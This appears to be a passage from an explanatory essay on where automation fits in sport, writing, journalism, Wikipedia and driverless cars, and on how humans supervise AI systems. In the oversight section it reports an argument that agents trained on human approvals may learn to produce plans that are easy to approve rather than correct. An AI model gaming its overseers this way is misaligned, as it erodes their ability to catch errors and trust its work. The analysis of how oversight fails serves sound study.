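Ace plays one opponent at a table with a fixed set of cameras, a much simpler setting than a team game on a field. Humanoid robots are further behind. Twelve teams entered the first official table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 (Zhang, *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, 2026). The robots chose their own shots but relied on ten cameras mounted around the table (Global Times, *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning*, 2026).

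At the same games, a humanoid robot played mixed doubles in tennis with a human partner, one at the front of the court and the other at the back. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) says they worked together seamlessly, but it was an exhibition, and dividing the court that way reduces the need to coordinate. In a singles match against the former champion Zheng Jie, a robot lost its balance chasing a high ball and fell on its back, but got up within seconds.

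These machines may be more useful to athletes as training partners than as rivals. Nature Asia (2026) reports that Kinjiro Nakamura, a former Olympic player, saw Ace play a shot that had seemed impossible and concluded that people could learn it too. Hirano thought that even top players could practise with Ace, but found it hard to play against because it has no emotions to exploit. Hirano attacks more when a human opponent seems discouraged, and a player who trained only with the robot would get no practice at that.

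## Where does automation fit in writing?

Writing is harder to divide between people and software than sport, where the organisers can decide which skill competitors have to supply themselves. People write for many different reasons, and what software can take over depends on the reason.

Writing falls between programming and music. People often write alone, and they can take their time checking a text before anyone reads it, much as programmers check code. But they also write to work out what they think, to agree on a wording with others, or to speak to a reader in their own name, and software can produce an excellent text without serving any of these purposes.

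### Five parts of writing

| Part | Can software do it? | What a reader or co-author may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to say | Partly. It can suggest points, but it doesn't know everything the writer knows or wants | The writer's own view |
| Drafting | Yes, often well | The writer's voice, and any problems the writer would have noticed while drafting |
| Revising | Yes, but it may change the meaning | A say in changes to wording that people had agreed on |
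| Checking facts | Partly, if the evidence is in documents it can read | The assurance that somebody has looked at the evidence |
| Answering for the text | No | Someone who can explain it, correct it and bear the consequences |

Software can do the first four parts of writing a letter that confirms a dental appointment. The letter's content comes from the appointment book, a receptionist can check the date in seconds, and the patient doesn't care whose voice the letter is in. The practice is still responsible if the date is wrong.

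### Speed and quality

Noy and Zhang (2023) provided early evidence that AI speeds up routine writing in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Today's models are far stronger, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

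Higher ratings don't always mean that a text works better. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a petition website that added an AI writing tool. The petitions changed but were no more successful. A petition's success may depend more on its cause and who shares it than on its prose.

Literary prose is a harder test. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) tested several AI models against writers with graduate training in creative writing. Both imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words, and readers compared the passages without knowing which were human. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked only from instructions and examples, but they preferred the AI passages when a model had been trained further on an author's complete works.

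The preference was not universal. For one imitation of Junot Díaz, all three expert readers found the human passage closer to the author's style. One complained that the AI version gave too much space to "overwrought metaphors" absent from the original.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can draft short passages that experts like. It is much weaker evidence about novels, because a novelist has to sustain a plot over hundreds of pages, and every passage in the experiment imitated a style that a human author had already invented.

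### Do texts become more alike?

If many writers use the same software, each text may improve while the texts become more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike.

A newer experiment helps show which part of writing keeps stories different from one another. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed short stories along a chain in which one contributor planned the story, the next drafted it, and others then reviewed and revised it twice. In some chains people did every step, in some AI did, and in the rest people did one kind of step and AI did the others. The experiment involved 333 people and produced 427 story versions.

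Other people rated each story's creativity out of 7. Stories written entirely by AI averaged 5.10, and stories written entirely by people averaged 4.35. To measure diversity, the researchers used software to estimate how similar in meaning each story was to others on the same theme, then subtracted the average from 1, so a higher score means more varied stories.

| What people did | Diversity |
|---|---|
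| Nothing | 0.19 |
| Reviewed | 0.21 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 |
| Planned | 0.36 |
| Revised | 0.40 |
| Everything | 0.53 |

Two of the AI chains independently produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. When AI revised a story, it mostly reworded or added detail, while people more often cut text or changed the plot.

Having a person write the plan restored about half of the lost diversity, even though AI wrote and revised everything after that. Having a person review the AI's draft restored almost none, because the AI could ignore the comments. Human feedback on a machine's draft may therefore do little to keep the result distinctive.

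Li and colleagues recommend having people do the planning, because stories that people revised had lower creativity ratings (4.54 on average). But the ratings of the four mixed arrangements did not differ significantly, and each arrangement had only 22 to 24 complete chains, so the evidence that human planning keeps stories varied is stronger than the evidence that human revision makes them worse. The study also used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, and paid volunteers from an online platform. None of the volunteers followed an idea from plan to finished story, as a novelist would.

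Outside the laboratory, the evidence that AI makes texts more alike is mixed. On the petition website, access to the AI tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.296. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found almost no effect on the similarity of students' texts, which was 0.788 without access to AI and 0.4% higher with it, a difference that chance could explain.

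One possible reason is that the students all wrote about the same reading material, so their texts were already very similar. People starting a petition choose their own subject, so their texts have more room to converge. Some students in the group without access may also have used AI, which would hide part of any effect.

The design of the software matters too. In an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023), essays became more alike when people wrote with a model tuned using human feedback, but not when they wrote with an untuned one. A tuned model tends to give everyone the kind of answer that most people like.

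Similarity does no harm in appointment letters and may even help, because patients know where to look for the date. In fiction, it harms readers as a group, because the stories become duller as a whole. Yet each author who accepts a popular idea from the software may get a better story, so no single author has much reason to refuse.

### Whose text is it?

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. It matters in writing because people who feel little attachment to a text may also feel less responsible for it.

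Dhillon and colleagues (2024) had 131 people write with no suggestions, with suggested sentences or with suggested paragraphs. Suggested paragraphs improved the writing most. But suggestions reduced the writers' sense of ownership, and longer ones reduced it more, according to a summary of the research in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025).

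That paper also describes an "AI Ghostwriter Effect". When AI wrote a whole message, people did not feel it was really theirs, yet they did not name the AI as its author, so the name on a message is a weak guide to who wrote it. In a follow-up study described in *AnchoredAI* (2025), people were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI.

Writers can keep more of their sense of ownership by doing more of the work. People who wrote longer instructions for the AI felt more ownership, as did those who worked its suggestions into the text by hand. According to *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a tool that tracked which words came from AI also helped, by making writers consider what the AI had contributed.

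The feeling can be misleading. In the story experiment, people rated their own creative contribution about equally in every role, even though the reviewers had hardly made the stories more varied. A writer who changed very little may therefore sincerely tell an editor that a text is "really theirs".

Writers also disagree about which part of the work they must do themselves. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* cites a study in which academic writers cared most about their ideas and content, and creative writers about form and language. Academic writers would therefore lose much less of what they care about by handing over the drafting than creative writers would.

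### Scripts and novels

Most novelists make their own agreements with publishers and aren't covered by a union contract. The closest thing to a common rule for fiction comes from the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers. The WGA made AI an issue in its 148-day strike in 2023. According to the union's magazine, Written By, studios were already looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers.

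Under the 2023 agreement, AI cannot count as a writer, and a studio cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require them to. The studio must also tell writers if any material it gives them was generated by AI.

According to the WGA, the current contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps all of these protections. It adds a requirement that studios notify the union in writing if they license members' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers.

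The contract protects authorship, which in film and television determines who gets paid. Without it, a studio could generate a poor first draft with AI and hire a writer to "revise" it for a lower fee, even if the writer had to replace nearly every line. The contract doesn't require anyone to write without AI, so a writer's credit doesn't mean that a person composed each sentence.

### News reports

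A reporter can automate much of a news story, but readers rely on somebody having found out what happened. In 2023, the Associated Press, a news agency, issued guidance telling its staff not to use ChatGPT to create publishable content. They were to treat any generative AI output as "unvetted source material", much like an anonymous tip, and journalists remained accountable for accuracy and fairness.

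The AP later relaxed its rule on drafting. In *Updates to generative AI standards*, Barrett describes experiments such as using AI to translate English stories into Spanish. The content still had to begin with an AP journalist's work, and a journalist had to edit and vet it before publication. The agency updated its standards again in October 2026, so the permitted uses may have changed (White, 2026, *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI*).

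The AP's rules mainly protect reporting, checking and accountability. Translation is a fairly safe task to automate first because an editor can compare the result with a story that a journalist has already checked. If software wrote the original story, the editor might have to ring the sources again.

AI can also help journalists with research. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*, reports that the newspaper has combined its tools for searching its archive, checking style and analysing documents. Between February and mid-June 2026, more than 100 of its journalists put about 4,500 questions to a tool for searching the Epstein files. The files contain too many documents for anyone to read quickly, but a journalist can open the one the tool identifies and check whether it supports the story.

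### An encyclopedia that anyone can edit

In March 2026, the volunteer editors of English Wikipedia went further and adopted a guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use the models to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use them to translate articles from other language versions of Wikipedia, under separate guidance.

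One reason to limit automation in writing is that checking text can take much longer than generating it. Suppose someone generates an article with 30 citations in a minute. If a volunteer needs five minutes to compare each citation with its source, checking them all takes two and a half hours. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, says that an AI agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a far larger scale than a human editor.

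The mistakes are also hard to spot. Wiki Education, a charity that trains new editors, examined articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. It reported in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that few of the articles cited invented sources. But more than two thirds failed verification, typically because a real source did not contain the information attributed to it. A volunteer who checks only that the source exists would miss these errors.

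Better models may weaken this argument. In June 2026, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that fabrication had decreased but was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). If software could reliably match each sentence to its source, a ban would need a different justification.

Some Wikipedia editors already have other reasons for wanting people to write the articles. One told Adair that human authorship was important to Wikipedians. Strangers also have to agree on an article's text, and English Wikipedia prohibits generative AI in the discussions where editors settle disagreements. An editor who objects to a sentence needs to argue with someone who has a view and can change their mind. If both sides pasted in AI-generated arguments, they could fill pages without learning what the other side would accept.

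The rule is difficult to enforce. Some people naturally write like an AI, so under the guideline, style alone is not enough evidence for sanctions.

### Does having something to say require drafting it?

In 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published an opinion article about government debt in the Wall Street Journal. One passage said a high bond yield "isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." When a reporter asked whether a chatbot had produced it, Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI. The Journal defended the article, but when Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, asked 24 American newspapers about their policies, no editor who replied would accept an opinion article written by AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*).

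People who side with the Journal can argue that readers wanted an experienced investor's judgement, and got it. Politicians have used speechwriters for generations, and voters still hold the politicians to what they say. On this view, drafting is a technical skill that many people with something to say lack. Rousse and Scapini describe an eight-year-old who made a song in an afternoon with ChatGPT and a music generator. She couldn't have composed it by hand, but she could tell when the lyrics didn't express what she meant.

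The story experiment gives this view some support. Most of what people put in their plans was still in the stories after the AI drafted and revised them, so a person's idea can shape a text they didn't write.

One argument against automating drafting is that people often don't know what they think until they try to write it down. Suppose a manager drafts a memo recommending that a bank close one of its branches. While trying to explain where elderly customers will go, the manager finds no good answer and changes the recommendation. Software asked for the same memo would probably have filled the gap with a plausible sentence about online banking. The manager might have approved that version, and the bank would have closed the branch.

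Wording can also convey part of a person's meaning. Rousse and Scapini describe a construction manager with fifteen years' experience who saw an AI draft a reply to a difficult coordination problem in seconds. The manager objected that it was "not my voice" and that people would know. Longtime colleagues can tell from a blunt or hesitant sentence how worried the writer is, and a smooth draft removes this information.

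The comparison with a speechwriter is also weaker than it seems. A good speechwriter asks what the politician means and points out when two promises conflict. Software can do this too, but only if the user wants questions rather than a finished speech. In Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, people who asked the AI to explain its code scored much better afterwards than those who only had it write the code. Writers who question a draft may similarly discover what they think.

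Drafting therefore seems separable when the writer has already settled the point and could defend it without the text. That covers most routine letters, and perhaps Druckenmiller's article, if he had been making its argument for years. Drafting is much less separable in a poem or in a memo about a decision that nobody has thought through. Even the planners in the story experiment had to write at least 60 words of their own before the AI took over. A manager unsure about the branch could likewise write a rough page of reasons before asking software for the memo.

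## How much supervision is still needed, and who should provide it?

A manager who has written out the reasons for closing a bank branch is well placed to check the memo that software drafts from them, but an employee who has to approve a hundred such memos by five o'clock is not, even if both sign the same form.

### What a supervisor needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes what a person needs in order to monitor an AI system and intervene. Signs of trouble have to reach the person, who has to notice them and interpret them correctly. The person also has to be able to act, and at least one available action has to help. The table applies these five needs to a lecturer who supervises software that grades exams.

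| Need | The lecturer has it if |
|---|---|
| Information | They can see the answers, the marking scheme and where the software was unsure |
| Time | They can correct a grade before students receive it |
| Competence | They could grade the exam themselves |
| Authority | They can change a grade, or hold back the results, without asking anyone |
| Manageable load | They have few enough answers to read each one attentively |

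In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes each to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt bored or useless.

After discussion, the groups preferred to concentrate on certain cases, such as unusual answers, very high or low scores, and students who had narrowly failed. They wanted the software to show which grades were least certain. Two of the four groups left out a button for accepting each grade, because the supervisor's job was to find the software's mistakes, not to regrade everything.

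The study did not measure how many wrong grades people found, so it cannot show which design works best. Sorting grades by the software's confidence can miss errors, because the software can give a wrong grade with high confidence. A lecturer who sorted them this way would also need to check a random sample of the high-confidence grades.

Sterz and others, cited by Faas and colleagues, argue that effective supervisors must intend to do the job properly and be in a fit state to do it. Paying people by the number of grades they approve gives them a reason not to look for mistakes.

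### Answering questions from driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars employ staff to help the cars in ambiguous situations, such as an unusual road closure, a service they call remote assistance. The car sends a request, and a staff member looks at what its sensors show and may suggest a path around the obstacle. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the suggestion.

Remote driving is different because the person controls the car. Tesla's staff can drive remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

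Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, or fewer if we count only the cars on the road. The fleet had grown to 3,500 by June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), so the ratio may have changed.

One person can cover so many cars because nobody watches them continuously. The number depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes:

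vehicles per person = share of time spent answering × time between one vehicle's requests ÷ time per request

Suppose each vehicle sends a request every five hours (300 minutes), each request takes two minutes to handle, and the employer wants staff to be busy 30% of the time. One person can then cover 0.3 × 300 ÷ 2 = 45 vehicles. If each request took 20 seconds, the same person could cover 270.

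These inputs are invented, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their cars need help. Waymo told the senator that a contact typically lasts only seconds and that the car usually resolves the problem before anyone answers.

Staff need idle time because requests arrive at random. Even someone who works alone and is idle 70% of the time will already be helping another car when three in ten requests arrive. But if ten people share 450 vehicles, standard queueing assumptions imply that all ten will be busy for fewer than one request in 800.

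### When every car asks at once

A shared pool of people works only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose a power cut makes all 450 cars send a request at once, and each request takes two minutes to answer. Ten people would need 90 minutes to answer them all. If each car then reached another dark traffic light every ten minutes and sent another request, 90 people would have to work without a pause to keep up.

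Nearly a third of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that the cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above the usual number and answers took longer, so some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

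Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, people had to retrieve it. The total includes stops for ordinary reasons such as traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the backlog. But Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that stalled cars blocked emergency crews and public transport in some cases.

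The evidence therefore supports the explanation that too many cars requested help at once, but most of it comes from Waymo, whose filing gives neither the number of requests nor the number of staff on duty. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so extra staff could not have helped a car that had no connection to them.

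Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the need for human help. The company can now mark an area as having a power outage, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, and it gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights surge. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it can make fewer cars available when its remote staff are stretched.

A hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025 shows the advantage of a fallback that doesn't wait for a human to respond. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes how Pony.ai's cars pulled over automatically. Once they were at the side of the road, remote assistance worker Yu Fei spent several hectic hours checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers.

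An earthquake would be a harder test because it could block roads as well as cut power and phone networks. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes software that grades students or selects job applicants. Article 14 concerns the design of the system. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act requires the people in charge to be able to watch for anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, interpret its output, and override or reverse it.

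Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The two articles deal directly with information, competence and authority. They are much vaguer about time and workload. A university must support its lecturer, but the Act sets no minimum time per answer or maximum number of answers.

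It also leaves open how supervisors should stay competent. A university could train a lecturer once and never ask them to grade an exam by hand again, whereas American nuclear operators must work a minimum number of shifts to keep an active licence. Mitchell and colleagues criticise supervision rules more broadly for listing what supervisors must be able to do but rarely addressing whether anyone could do it at every decision.

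### Should the law insist on a person?

One reason to require human oversight is that developers can't foresee every failure, even with testing. Another is that a person may notice an injustice that the software's measurements leave out. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They accept that it often fails but want organisations to strengthen it by dividing it among several people. For example, a radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might look for patterns of error across thousands, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to have the system retrained.

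When Gaube and colleagues applied their scheme to hiring, they found that if two official supervisors divided the work, each might leave a problem to the other.

Mitchell and colleagues also want better oversight, but they argue that using AI agents erodes the alertness, judgement and skill that oversight requires. People who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. If developers then train the software on those approvals as a sign of good work, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

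That feedback loop is a plausible danger, but it has not been measured. The evidence on skill decay is mixed, even for doctors who used AI for months, so it doesn't fully support the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen. They also reply to the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that a tired supervisor may not read them and that a convincing explanation can be wrong.

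The third objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, won't need oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that software serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. Their reply is persuasive for an agent that runs someone's business correspondence, but less so for narrow tasks with dependable automatic checks, where a person may already have nothing useful to add.

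Their practical proposals don't depend on settling that argument. Besides planting known errors and having people regularly work without AI, an employer can have workers record their own view before seeing the software's, and rotate them between tasks. It can also check whether reviews are getting faster while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse them to judge staff.

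### Who gets the blame

Some critics argue that a supervisor with no real power protects the organisation instead of the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an accident happens, the supervisor takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, adds that a promise of human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable, so an agency adopts software it should have rejected.

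Suppose it takes two minutes to grade an answer carefully. If the university allows a lecturer 20 minutes, they can check 10 of the 82 answers. The university shouldn't blame the lecturer for a mistake in one of the other 72, because it decided how much time to allow.

Supporters of oversight can reply that removing the lecturer would leave students with nobody to appeal to. One grader in the workshops insisted that someone had to be responsible and "we can't say it is the AI". Some supervisors also deserve blame. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, had almost two hours of warning signs and a second navigation system that showed the right position.

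These replies justify holding someone responsible, but not defaulting to the last person who handled the work. Responsibility should fall on those who could have prevented the harm. The lecturer should answer for an error they saw and ignored, the university for setting an impossible workload, and the developer for hiding how uncertain the software's output was. Green would go further and require government agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. That puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which can run a test, instead of on a supervisor who can only discover the problem after something has gone wrong.

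### When a person makes things worse

Even a conscientious supervisor with full authority can do more harm than good. Suppose software makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A reviewer catches 6 of them but also wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct decisions, which is about 50, leaving about 54 mistakes instead of 10. To avoid adding mistakes overall, the reviewer could wrongly change no more than about one correct decision in 1,700.

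The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a missed mistake could kill a patient and a wrong change only meant repeating a blood test, the reviewer might still be worth having.

Senator Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that a car's ability to reject advice is not complete protection, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

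Waiting for a person can cause harm even when the person would have given the right answer. Waymo had introduced requests for human confirmation as a precaution when it had fewer cars. During a blackout in San Francisco, with hundreds of cars on the road, those requests helped to block the streets.

A person is unlikely to improve a decision if the machine is more accurate and the person has no extra information, as with the fake hotel reviews. They also can't help if the harm occurs before they can respond. An employer may still have good reasons to involve someone, such as to explain a decision to the person it affects, but shouldn't count that as a safety check.

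### Alternatives to constant watching

Where people supervise badly, an organisation can use other protections, each with its own weakness.

| Protection | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fallback | A safe state is easy to reach | The machine has to recognise that it is in trouble |
| Sampling and audit | Mistakes are fairly common and people can still correct them | Rare mistakes escape the sample |
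| Automated monitors | A program can test for the fault | The monitor may share the system's blind spots |
| Limits on where or when a system operates | The operator can predict dangerous conditions | Fewer people get the service, and conditions can change suddenly |
| Liability | Victims can trace the harm to a company that can pay | Payment comes after the harm |

Automatic fallback is the only one of these that can bring a vehicle to safety within seconds. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Senator Markey's office points out that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place without help. A stopped vehicle can also endanger other people by blocking a fire engine.

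Checking a random sample suits work whose results can wait. If software gets 3% of 10,000 grades wrong, a lecturer who carefully checks 100 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and can then hold back the results and investigate. If the software gets only one grade in 1,000 wrong, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a system is unreliable, but it is likely to miss rare mistakes, including serious ones.

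Limits and liability put the duty on the company instead of an individual supervisor. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that, after robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas adopted rules requiring driverless fleets to have licences and emergency response plans. Liability gives a company a reason to find problems that regulators haven't thought of, but only if the company expects to pay for them.

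### Choosing and checking the supervisors

Human supervisors remain useful for ambiguous cases that can wait for an answer, provided they know enough to answer well. Companies and their critics disagree about how to establish that supervisors know enough. For example, about half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, but Senator Markey's office argues that anyone who influences a car on American roads should generally have an American licence.

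Waymo replies that it trains these workers in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, certifies them for each type of request, recertifies them every six months and sends the most complex cases to a team in the United States. A licence shows only that someone once passed a general driving test. The workers' accuracy on recorded requests, including some where the obvious answer is wrong, would be better evidence that they can do this job.

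The people who check the supervisors should not profit from finding no problems. Waymo paid for an outside audit of its remote assistance in 2025, which is better than relying on its own inspectors, but the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. To judge whether a fleet has enough staff, a regulator could ask how many requests the cars send, how many people are on duty and how long the cars wait. It should ask for these figures for the worst hour of the year as well as the average, because requests can surge when, for example, traffic lights fail in San Francisco.
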